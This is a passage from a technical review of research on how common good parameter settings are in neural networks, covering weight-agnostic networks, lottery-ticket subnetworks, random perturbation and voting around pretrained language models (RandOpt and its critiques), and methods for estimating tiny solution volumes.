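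Even a wide region around the line would be a tiny share of the space. Suppose the network tolerated noise as large as the shared weight, which typically puts the weights at an angle of about 45 degrees to the line. If we draw 52 weights independently from a standard normal distribution, the chance of landing within 45 degrees of a given line is about one in 300 million. The hit rate could be higher than this, because there can be good regions elsewhere, including mirror images made by flipping the signs of weights. But the calculation shows how a network can work with nearly any shared weight and still hardly ever work with independent ones.

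### Selection moved into the wiring

Each swing-up search tested 192 networks per generation for 1,024 generations, or about 197,000 networks in total. With six runs per network, each search took about 1.2 million episodes, and Gaier and Ha repeated the search nine times. A biped search tested about 983,000 networks. The final networks need no weight training because selection has already adapted their wiring to the task.

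We estimate that this wiring contains about 440 bits of information. The initial swing-up networks have about three connections, and each inserted unit or new connection adds one, so reaching 52 connections takes about 49 additions. Each addition selects one of at most about 500 options, such as which connection to split and which activation function to use, which takes about nine bits. Storing the fixed swing-up network's 71 weights at six bits each would take about the same space. The search may have needed to supply far fewer than 440 bits, since many other wirings might work equally well.

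Measuring how common good wirings are would require testing random wirings of a given size, but the early generations of the search give a hint. After eight generations, the search had tested about 1,500 small networks, and the example Gaier and Ha show from this stage performs poorly with nearly all weights.

*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) cites the result as evidence that topology alone can encode useful biases, but the activation functions are part of the solution too. The swing-up network relies on a Gaussian unit and inverters. Gaier and Ha suspect that the variety of functions is essential, though they did little to test this.

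The networks found by the search are much smaller than the usual ones. Google Research's *Exploring Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* shows a biped network with 44 connections next to a hand-designed one with 2,760. The networks are small partly because the ranking penalises extra connections, so their size isn't independent evidence that the tasks are easy.

### Evolving the units of a random network

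Pedersen and Risi (2023), in *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks*, evolved a network's units rather than its wiring or weights. They used a standard wiring with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, drew independent random weights, and never changed them. In the simplest version, each unit has two adjustable numbers, one that scales its input and one that is added to it. In a more complex version, each unit also has a memory of its own previous state.

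The next table gives the average scores of the best run, with the number of evolved parameters in brackets.

| Task | Simple units | Units with memory | Same network, evolved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up | 892 (396) | 916 (1,259) | 922 (9,089) |
| Biped | 239 (440) | 295 (1,325) | 318 (11,716) |
| Car racing | 820 (1,686) | 822 (5,218) | 752 (91,523) |

On swing-up and car racing, both versions beat the best shared-weight scores of Gaier and Ha. Pedersen and Risi warn that the methods used different search algorithms, so the comparison is not exact. Their poor result for evolved weights on car racing may also be due to a population of 128, which is small for a search over 91,523 weights.

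These networks do have independent random weights, but their scores are not hit rates either, because the search adapted the units to one particular draw of the weights and evaluated roughly 550,000 candidates per run on swing-up. Scaling a unit's input has the same effect as multiplying all its incoming weights by one number, so the search over simple units still adjusts the effective weights, but in groups. Its success shows that adjusting a few hundred numbers can produce a good policy in a network with thousands of weights.

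### Good subnetworks inside random networks

In other experiments, researchers start with a large random network and remove connections until the rest performs well. The idea came from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis. They found that a large network contains small subnetworks that train well alone if they start from their original random weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) then found that some subnetworks do fairly well even before their weights are trained.

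Zhou and colleagues described a subnetwork by a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. Their simplest network for recognising handwritten digits has about 266,000 weights. With random weights it gets 10% of digits right, the same as chance, and a random mask doesn't help. They therefore trained a copy of the network, noted which weights ended up large, and kept only those weights in the untrained original. This raised its accuracy to nearly 40%. Also deleting the weights that had changed sign during training raised it to about 80%.

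They then trained the mask directly by gradient descent, leaving the weights at their random values. The best version reduced each weight to a constant with a random sign and rescaled the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. It reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. Gaier and Ha's best digit network reached 91.9% with one shared weight, after a search through about 3.9 million wirings.

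*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this to much larger networks with an algorithm called edge-popup. The algorithm never changes the weights. It gives each one a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. After each batch of images, gradient descent raises the scores of connections that would move the next unit's input in a direction that reduces the loss. It also updates the scores of unused connections, so they can return.

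On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a subnetwork with 20.6 million random weights, found within a network of 69 million, classified 73.3% of images correctly. A conventionally trained network with 21.8 million weights did equally well, and the full 69-million-weight network reaches 78.1% when trained. The subnetwork's accuracy fell to 68% when the weights came from a normal distribution instead of being constants with random signs.

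Ramanujan and colleagues point out that their subnetworks, unlike Gaier and Ha's networks, are not weight-agnostic. Each mask fits one particular set of random values. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses a single random network for thousands of tasks, with a different mask for each one. The weights are the same for every task, so anything specific to a task must be in its mask.

### Why a good subnetwork almost has to exist

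The digit network has 266,000 weights and therefore about 2^266,000 possible masks. For the ImageNet network, about 2^61,000,000 masks keep exactly 30% of its 69 million weights.

Ramanujan and colleagues use these numbers to explain why good subnetworks exist. Let q be the probability that one subnetwork's random weights are close enough to those of a good trained network, and let S be the number of subnetworks. If we treat the subnetworks as independent, the probability that none is good enough is (1 − q)^S, the same as the probability of S failed guesses in a row. This probability approaches zero as S grows, however small q is.

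The same formula shows why the existence of a good subnetwork is very weak evidence about the hit rate. In the digit network, a good subnetwork is likely to exist even if q is only somewhat larger than one in 2^266,000, a difficulty of almost 266,000 bits.

Applying a random mask to random weights is equivalent to drawing a new network in which each weight has some chance of being zero. Averaged over many random networks, the share of masks that work is therefore the hit rate for sparse networks, meaning the probability that one drawn at random works. In the digit experiment, random masks did no better than chance. Gradient descent found the masks that worked, just as it finds good weights in ordinary training.

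Later theorems make the existence argument exact. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a sufficiently wide random network, twice as deep as a given target network, almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates the target. Their proof requires a very wide random network because each target weight needs a separate random weight close to it. With uniform draws between −1 and 1, coming within 0.001 of a target weight of 0.3 takes about a thousand draws on average.

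*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) showed that far fewer random weights are needed if several are added together to approximate each target weight. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, and on average roughly 450 of these have sums within 0.001 of a target weight of 0.3. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, so the number of random weights needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. For a target network with l layers of d units, the random network has to be wider by a factor of about log(dl). *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) independently proved a similar logarithmic bound. Later papers extended these results to other architectures. For example, *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) covers the attention layers used in language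 models.

Pensia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, one random network can be pruned to approximate every target of a given size, as long as the target's weights are not too large. If the targets are policies, the random network contains approximations of every policy of that size, from the best to the worst. The theorem would hold even if only one target in a trillion could perform the task, so it gives no reason to think that good policies are more common than bad ones.

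It also gives no efficient way to find the good ones. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork. Gradient descent on scores works well in practice, and newer studies try to improve on it. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) uses evolution to search for masks. *Double-Scoring* (2026) modifies edge-popup to find good subnetworks more reliably, with about as much computation as ordinary training.

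Searching over masks that delete whole units can achieve less than searching over masks that delete individual weights. Malach and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, deleting whole units is about as powerful as leaving the hidden weights random and training only the output weights. *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (Gallicchio and Scardapane, 2020) surveys networks with random hidden weights, which train very fast because finding the output weights is usually a simple linear regression. But these networks may need exponentially many random units to imitate even one ReLU unit, whereas a mask over individual weights can do it with far fewer.

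## Random changes to pretrained language models

A language model is also a policy, because it chooses each next word from the text so far. It can have billions of weights, too many to expect to find a good model by guessing them all. Gan and Isola instead randomly sampled weights near those of pretrained models, and found that many of the altered copies did as well as the original or better. Later studies reproduced the gains but disagree about their cause.

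### Solution density

Gan and Isola call the local hit rate around a pretrained model its solution density. For a margin m, it is:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005.

Researchers made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and added random noise to each copy's weights. The share of copies that at least matched the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. The share that beat the original by at least five percentage points also rose with model size.

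The figures of 64% and 60% use a margin of zero, so they include copies that only tie with the original. At this margin, a model that gets every question wrong has a solution density of 100% if its copies also get every question wrong. If noise changed some right answers to wrong ones and some wrong answers to right ones, without changing the model's overall ability, about half of the copies would match or beat the original. The figures for the largest model are not far above half, so they are weak evidence that most copies are better than the original. They do show that noise that nearly always damages a small model leaves a large one about as capable as before.

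Gan and Isola also asked whether the same copies do well on every task. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. The result is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task, 1 if the rankings are unrelated, and up to about 1.17 if copies that do well on one task tend to do badly on others. This measure rose with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that the copies are specialists that improve on some tasks and get worse on others.

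Unreliable scores would have a similar effect. If all the copies were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated and the measure would be close to 1. Ranking the same copies on two separate sets of questions from one task would show how much of the disagreement is due to luck.

### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned this sampling into a training method called RandOpt:

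1. Make N noisy copies of the model, usually 5,000. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on the same 200 training questions.
3. Keep the K best copies, usually 50.
4. Let these copies answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

The scores don't affect where the next copy is drawn, so this is pure random search around a fixed point. With equal training compute, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most comparisons. On Countdown, it raised the score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 10.8% to 63.6%, and that of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 64.8% to 85.0%. However, RandOpt needs 50 answers to every question, while the other methods need one. When Gan and Isola also let the other methods vote over 50 answers, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with the OLMo model.

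RandOpt scored close to zero at every model size when the models had not been pretrained, and it did not improve GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion weights. In a later abstract, Gan and Isola write that experts are also scarce around "insufficiently trained models", so size alone does not make them common.

A small experiment suggests what pretraining contributes. Gan and Isola trained networks to predict the next value of a curve from the values before it. One network learned from a mixture of sine waves, straight lines, square waves and other shapes, another learned from straight lines only, and a third had no training. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each and tested them on a straight line:

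- The copies of the untrained network behaved almost identically, and none continued the line. Stronger noise made them differ, but still produced no good predictions.
- The copies of the network trained on mixed shapes continued the curve in many different ways, and the best five followed the line closely.
- The network trained on lines was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it.

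Gan and Isola conclude that variety in pretraining appears to be critical, but a similar experiment in Liu's *When does RandOpt work?* suggests that noise can help after narrow pretraining too, as long as the new task leaves room for improvement. Liu pretrained a network only on sine waves, then had it generate sequences up to 20 times longer than those in pretraining. For sequences five times longer, RandOpt cut the error from 0.563 to 0.081, while Adam, a standard gradient method, cut it to 0.234. Adding noise to only the last layer cut it to 0.124. Liu warns that the results can change a lot with the random seed.

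### Format and reasoning

A model can fail a test question by writing the right answer in the wrong format. On GSM8K, the instructions ask for the final answer after a particular marker, and a strict grading program rejects answers without it. Gan and Isola therefore separated format fixes from corrected answers for a Qwen model with three billion weights. The vote of 50 copies got 86.7% of the 1,319 test questions right. Compared with the original model, it fixed the format of a right answer on 19.0% of all questions and corrected a wrong answer on another 12.3%. It failed only 0.7% that the original had got right.

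Format therefore accounts for about 60% of the newly correct answers. These figures also imply that the original model scored about 56% under strict marking. Gan and Isola report 79.8% for the same model in their main results, presumably with more lenient marking.

The 12.3% comes from a vote, so it does not measure how often a single noisy copy reasons better than the original. Voting can correct the errors of a model that solves a problem only some of the time, even if no copy is better.

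Random changes can succeed so often partly because some of the gains come from better formatting. A model needs only a shift in the probabilities of a few words to write a marker before its answer, and many different changes to the weights can cause that shift. Something similar may happen in Atari games where always pressing the same button scores well.

### Near a good model and from scratch

A solution density of 60% is almost no evidence of how likely we are to guess a competent model from scratch. Suppose a model has seven billion weights, initialised from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the pretrained weights puts nearly every copy at about the same distance from the pretrained model. A random initialisation has a probability of at most about 2 to the power of minus nine billion of landing within that distance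 of any particular point.

Reaching the neighbourhood therefore has a difficulty of at least nine billion bits, and drawing a copy there that matches the original adds 0.7 bits. The nine-billion-bit figure is not an estimate of the difficulty of guessing a competent model from scratch, because competent models surely exist in other parts of the space too. But the comparison shows that a high hit rate within the neighbourhood adds practically nothing to the hit rate across the whole space.

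### Lucky copies

Finite tests can make improvements look more common than they are. Suppose noise changes the result on 20% of questions, with gains and losses equally likely, so that no copy is better than the original. About 7% of copies would still appear to gain at least five points on a test of 200 questions, compared with only about one in 36,000 on a test of 1,319. But if a copy only had to at least match the original's score, about half would pass however long the test was.

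Every copy is also compared with the same score from the original model. If the original happens to do badly on the chosen questions, most copies will seem better, and drawing more copies does not correct the error.

Picking the best copy adds a further bias. In this example, the best of 5,000 copies would appear almost 12 points better than the original on the 200 selection questions but would be no better on new ones. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found nearly this pattern when they repeated the Countdown experiment with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The best copy gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new questions, top copies averaged 69.7%, hardly better than the 69.4% for random copies. The original scored 67.7%, and its gap from the random copies is only about three questions, which could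 easily be luck.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, looked for one good copy instead of a group that votes. Their method fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next copy, searching only combinations of 64 random directions. With 200 copies, it matched or beat the best of RandOpt's 1,000 in most settings, though often by less than the variation between runs.

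In one GSM8K run, all 200 copies were also tested on new questions. Copies with higher selection scores tended to have higher test scores, but only up to a selection score of about 80%. Above that, selection scores rose as high as 88% while test scores stayed at about 68%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copies that the method chose had the highest selection scores of any method but did slightly worse on the test than the original model.

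In one of Cendra and colleagues' ten runs on Countdown with a three-billion-weight Qwen model, the chosen copy scored 34.5% on the test, compared with 15.5% for the original model and 21.3% for the next-best run. They could not find that region again, even when they searched the same 64 directions. Five RandOpt runs of 1,000 copies each produced none as good. If such a copy would have stood out during selection, the rule of 3 puts its local hit rate below about 0.06%. Large improvements are evidently rare around this model, though small ones may be common.

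### How much comes from voting

The next table compares test scores for the best single copy and for a vote. The first two rows are Gan and Isola's results, with the single-copy scores as Cendra and colleagues quote them. The third row comes from Cendra and colleagues' RandOpt runs. The last comes from *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026), which adjusts the noise to suit each type of layer.

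| Task and size of Qwen model | Original | Best single copy | Vote | Copies tried | Copies voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 58.8% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 5,000 | 50 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 43.2% | 48.5% | 59.7% | 5,000 | 50 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 15.5% | 18.9% | 50.1% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 12.4% | 16.2% | 38.4% | 3,000 | 25 |

The best copy alone provides about half of the gain on GSM8K and 10% to 15% of the gain on Countdown. Some single copies are therefore better than the original, but most of the gain on Countdown appears only when copies vote.

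A vote among several copies can be much more accurate than a single copy because all the copies that are right give the same answer, while those that are wrong often give different ones. Suppose 20 copies each have a 20% chance of solving a problem, and their wrong answers are all different. The right answer gets four votes on average, and each wrong answer gets one.

Yoshihara and Hamade found that voting can work without selection. On GSM8K, a vote among all 25 copies made with their adjusted noise beat ordinary RandOpt, which used the best 25 of 300 copies. Their noise produced more high-scoring copies, but they estimate that this would reduce the number of copies needed by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8, while the observed reduction was at least twelvefold. Most of the gain was associated with how the correct answers were distributed, since voting helps when enough copies are right on many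 questions, not when nearly all are right on a few. The comparison also shows that the local hit rate depends on how the noise is spread across the layers.

Adaptive search remains far better for finding a single good model. With a budget equivalent to about 3,000 copies, ES produced a model that scored 35.7% on Countdown, while the best of 3,000 random copies scored 16.2%.

### The same gains from a frozen model

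Dufour and colleagues asked whether RandOpt needs to change the weights. They first confirmed that RandOpt improves scores, using Gan and Isola's published code. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, it gained 25.2 points on Countdown, 19.0 on MATH-500 and 2.1 on GSM8K.

They then added noise to smaller parts of the model, which processes text through a series of blocks. Changing any single block produced a substantial part of the Countdown gain, and changing only one component of the first block produced at least 85% of it.

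Finally, Dufour and colleagues left every weight unchanged and added random numbers to the model's logits, the scores it computes for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The model here chooses the token with the highest logit. Each "copy" had its own list of random numbers, one per token, which stayed the same for every step and every question. One copy's list might therefore always slightly raise the logit for "so" and lower the one for "therefore". Selection and voting worked as before.

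The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 50 voters. "Averaged weights" means merging selected copies into one model. "Ordinary sampling" means asking the original model 50 times, with random word choices, and taking a vote among all the answers. In MBPP, the model writes short computer programs. In ROCStories, it puts the sentences of a story in the right order, and in USPTO, it picks which of ten classes a chemical reaction belongs to.

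| Task | Original | Weight noise | Output bias | Ordinary sampling | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 62.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| ROCStories | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
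| USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% | 31.9% |

Output bias with 1,000 candidates matched or beat weight noise with 5,000 on five of the seven tasks. Dufour and colleagues also compared the two with 5,000 candidates each, on four models and seven tasks. In 22 of the 28 comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant. Output bias was significantly better in three and worse in three.

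Ordinary sampling also came close to weight noise on most tasks, which conflicts with Gan and Isola's own control. They reported that voting over ordinary samples scored 66.8% on Countdown with this model and 12.8% with the three-billion-weight Qwen model. Dufour and colleagues used the same prompts and scoring but got 92.0% and 56.1%. The two teams may have sampled at different temperatures, which control how random the word choices are. Much of RandOpt's apparent advantage over plain voting depends on which control is right.

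Selection matters more for weak models. On Countdown with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights, ordinary sampling reached 24.9%, weight noise 33.2% and output bias 40.4%. A fixed bias or weight change can be selected on one set of questions and reused on new ones, which isn't possible with ordinary sampling because it makes fresh random choices for every question.

Selection can also favor models that give the same answer every time. On USPTO, always naming the most common class scores 31.9%, and all three Qwen models ended at exactly that score, whether changed by weight noise or output bias. The three-billion-weight model rose from 7.0%, but this is not evidence that it understood chemistry better.

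Dufour and colleagues explain the match between the methods by arguing that small changes to the weights mainly shift the logits. They compared the shift predicted by a linear approximation with the real effect. With a noise size of 0.001, the approximation correctly predicted 90% of the changes in the model's preferred next token. At 0.004 it predicted 47%, and at 0.006 only 25%. The approximation is therefore much more accurate at the smallest noise size RandOpt uses than at 0.005, the size Gan and Isola used to measure solution density.

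The approximation is also compatible with real experts existing. Small weight changes made by ordinary training act through the logits too, and unlike a fixed bias, their effect can differ from one question to the next. A fixed bias is also itself a small change to the policy, which a programmer could store as extra weights. The frozen-model result shows that shallow changes in word preference, combined with selection and voting, are enough to produce gains of this size, but it does not show that better policies are rare nearby.

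Dufour and colleagues also checked whether the best copies cluster in one region, and found that the noise directions of the top 50 were as unrelated as those of random pairs. But this test can easily miss a shared direction, because copies that had one helpful direction in common among billions would look almost as unrelated. The averaged weights in the table are more informative, because averaging cancels unrelated noise and preserves any change the copies share. Averaging gained little or nothing on most tasks.

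An experiment with an image model of 6.7 billion weights had a similar result. Dufour and colleagues made copies of the model with added noise and trained a new classifier on each copy's features. On two tests with unfamiliar kinds of images, this method raised accuracy on the hardest group by at most one point, while adding random biases to the outputs raised it by five to six points.

They concede that their results do not rule out useful structure near pretrained weights. They also tested language models only up to seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion.

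### Constant shifts inside the model

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose a different explanation, based on how fine-tuning works. A model represents its input at each layer as a list of numbers, the hidden state. They found that fine-tuning mostly moves the hidden states of all inputs in the same direction. They therefore trained only one list of numbers per layer and added it to the hidden state for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this constant shift raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method with about a hundred times as many parameters, reached 74.5%.

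If a constant shift is enough to bring out an ability, random noise might sometimes cause a suitable shift, and should do so more often when a wide range of shifts works. To measure this range, Gröger and colleagues changed the length of trained shifts and rotated them towards random directions. They defined the size of the range as the share of these altered shifts that kept at least half of the original gain.

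They then searched for experts among noisy copies of the 18 models. For each noise size they made 300 copies, scored them on 32 questions or instructions, and tested the best 20 on another 64. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on the second set.

On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the re-tested copies were experts, but only the best 20 copies were re-tested. Four experts among all 300 copies drawn would be a local hit rate of 1.3%, or somewhat more if the first test missed some. Copies can also pass a 64-question test by luck. If noise changes the result on 20% of questions, as in the earlier example, about 3.5% of copies with no real advantage would pass. Ten of the 18 models had expert shares of 3% or less, so any experts found there could have passed by luck.

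Larger models did not always have a higher share. It was 87% for a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights, 25% for one with seven billion and 12% for a newer Qwen model with 27 billion. One possible reason is that better models have less room to gain 10 points, a problem for any measure of density that counts gains over the model's own score.

Experts were much rarer for nine other behaviours, such as copying the input, answering in bullet points or applying a letter cipher. On average, 1.3% of the re-tested copies were experts, and only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour had any. No model had an expert at answering in French, talking like a pirate or acting as a grumpy critic. Trained shifts could make models answer in French, so the lack of French experts does not mean that the models lacked the ability.

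These three behaviours also had the smallest regions. Gröger and colleagues divided the combinations into quarters by region size. The share with an expert was 0% in the quarter with the smallest regions, then rose to 3%, 10% and 17% as region size increased. Among the eight models with at least one expert, the rank correlation between region size and expert share was 0.43.

This supports their account, but other explanations also fit. Trained shifts also tended to be more successful at producing behaviours with larger regions, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 within each model. Some behaviours may be easier to bring out by any method, which would make their regions larger and experts more common.

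Geometry also makes it unlikely that noise lands in these regions by chance. A trained shift typically keeps half its effect when rotated by up to 50 degrees, but in 2,000 dimensions the chance that a random direction falls within 50 degrees of a given one is less than one in 10²⁰⁰. So either noise in the weights produces shifts that are far from random, or the experts work without entering the region. On GSM8K, the experts' changes to the hidden states were typically about 77 degrees from the trained shift. The comparison is rough, because the 50-degree figure comes from other behaviours and longer shifts keep their effect at wider angles.

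Gröger and colleagues also trained a constant shift to imitate each GSM8K expert. It reproduced 48% of the experts' improvement, compared with 92% when they used the same method to imitate a trained shift. About half of the experts' improvement therefore needs another explanation.

### Telling the explanations apart

If Gan and Isola are right, many individual copies are truly better at a task, so their advantage should hold on new questions and differ between tasks in a repeatable way. Weight noise should also begin to beat random output biases in models much larger than seven billion weights, if those models have kinds of expertise that a fixed word preference cannot bring out.

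If Dufour and colleagues are right, most single altered copies should be about as good as the original on new questions, and the gain should come from voting, with some help from selection in weak models. Any source of varied answers should then work about as well as weight noise. The evidence from models with up to seven billion weights mostly favours this account, especially on Countdown. But their account does not fully explain why the best single copies of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model gained nine points on GSM8K, although better formatting could be responsible for much of that gain.

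The constant-shift account makes two predictions about single copies that the voting account does not. Experts should be common for behaviours with large regions, even after allowing for how easy each behaviour is to train. It also predicts that replacing an expert's effect on the hidden states with its average over many inputs would preserve most of the gain.

A direct test would add random noise to the weights of several hundred copies of a 32-billion-weight model and score every copy on thousands of new questions with lenient marking. Using two separate sets of questions per task would show which differences between copies are repeatable. The same test could then be run with random output biases and random constant shifts, each adjusted to change as many answers as the weight noise does. This would show whether changing the weights finds better policies more often than these simpler methods.

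## Estimating volumes too small to find by guessing

Pure guessing can measure a hit rate only if it produces some hits. When Oller and colleagues drew 10,000 networks per architecture and none solved Pendulum, the hit rate could have been 0.03% or one in a trillion. Researchers have found several ways to study smaller shares of parameter space, mostly to learn why trained image classifiers work on new images. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues also tested control policies in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018).

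### Guessing until a classifier fits its data

Guessing can remain feasible if the task is very small. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights for an image classifier, checked whether the classifier got every training image right, and drew again if it did not. They call this "guess and check", and it is essentially the method Schmidhuber and colleagues had used on sequences. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. It had to distinguish two kinds of image, such as two handwritten digits, given 2 to 32 training examples.

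The training sets were this small because the number of guesses needed rises exponentially with the number of images. Someone who labels images by tossing a coin will, on average, get all of them right once in 65,536 attempts with 16 images and once in 4.3 billion with 32.

Chiang and colleagues were more interested in how well the networks that fit the training images do on new ones than in how often a guess fits. Even if only one network in a billion fit the training images, nearly all of those that did could still do well on new images. The same LeNet can also get all its training images right and all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those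 that also work on new data occupy far more volume than those that don't.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put the trained networks in this comparison at a disadvantage. They made 2,000 networks by guessing and 2,000 by training, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights starting between −1 and 1, the guessed networks averaged 82.8% on new images and the trained ones 83.6%. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights in larger layers, the trained networks reached 96.3%.

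Large starting weights hurt SGD because they make the network's outputs large. Once such a network fits the training images, its loss is almost zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes and training stops. Guessing avoids this problem because the overall scale of a layer's weights does not affect which output is larger.

Peleg and Hein also took guessed networks that already fit the training images and trained them further with SGD. Nearly all of them improved on new images. The settings that work best on new images therefore seem to fill only a small part of the region that fits the training images, at least with so little training data.

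They then varied the size of three kinds of network, using up to 32 digits or 24 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. Widening the layers hardly changed the chance that a guess fits or how well the guessed networks did on new images, though trained networks did better on new images when widened. Adding layers made a fit less likely and the guessed networks worse on new images. So the share of settings that fit depends on how the extra weights are arranged, as it did for small controllers.

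The effects of width and depth depend on the model. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* analyses matrix factorisation, a simpler model that fits data with a product of several tables of weights. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the tables get wider, but better as more tables are multiplied together. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect for depth.

The equivalent question for a policy is how many of the networks that score well in a few episodes also score well in new ones. The classifier experiments don't measure this. The closest evidence comes from a single network, the Frostbite one, which kept scoring well from new starting points.

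### Counting rare settings step by step

Someone assigning 600 images to ten classes at random would get them all right once in 10^600 attempts. Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of this size with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count how many states of a system have each energy. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) had already used it to estimate how many weight settings give each level of training error.

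The method compares how many settings have neighbouring scores instead of waiting for a guess to reach a rare score. The earlier toy policy has 20 weights, each +1 or −1, and one correct setting. If a setting has 19 weights right, one of its 20 possible flips leads to the correct setting, while every flip from the correct setting leads to one with 19 right. Since every flip can be reversed, there are 20 times as many settings with 19 right as with 20. By the same reasoning, there are 9.5 times as many with 18 right as with 19. Continuing down to zero and adding up the counts shows that the correct setting is one of 2^20, without having to guess it.

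In a real network nobody knows these ratios in advance, so the algorithm learns them during a random walk. It keeps an estimate g of how many settings have each score, starting with the same value for all of them, and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and score the new setting.
2. Move to it with probability g(old score)/g(new score), or with certainty if this ratio is above one.
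3. Multiply the estimate for the current score by a factor f, which is about 2.7 at first. This makes the walk less likely to return to that score.
4. Once the walk has visited all the scores about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue, until f is almost one.

Common scores quickly get high estimates, which pushes the walk towards rare ones. If the walk visits every score equally often, the estimates must be proportional to the true counts.

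Pakman and colleagues used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, and tracked both training and test accuracy. The table shows results for their basic network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). "Typical" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images, and "trained" is the average after gradient descent.

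| Training images | Digits, typical | Digits, trained | Clothing, typical | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training generally shrinks as the data grow. It shrank between 30 and 300 images for every network they tried, but the pattern was weaker between 300 and 600 images. In that range, the advantage of SGD, which uses a small batch of images at a time, shrank in only three of six cases.

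Part of the narrowing may also come from measuring the gap in percentage points, since two high accuracies can differ by only a few points. The ratio of the typical fitting network's errors to the trained network's rose on digits, from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600, but fell on clothing from 1.7 to 1.4.

These results don't include a hit rate because Pakman and colleagues, to save time, restricted the walk to settings with at most five training errors and a narrow range of test accuracies. This gives the relative number of settings within that range, but not their share of the whole space. A walk over all possible scores would also give the share, because the counts must add up to 2^N for N weights, but even the restricted runs took up to 645 hours, almost four weeks.

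The same algorithm could in principle work on a small controller, with return in place of accuracy. Pendulum looks like a good candidate, because its penalties vary gradually and guessing never came close to the threshold. Every network would have to start from the same positions, so that a given parameter setting always got the same score. The method would do no better than guessing on a task that gives no reward until everything is right, like the all-or-nothing version of the toy example.

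### Measuring the region around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and estimate the volume of the surrounding region where networks behave almost identically to it. They measure differences in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The region contains every setting of the weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights without the average divergence exceeding 0.01.

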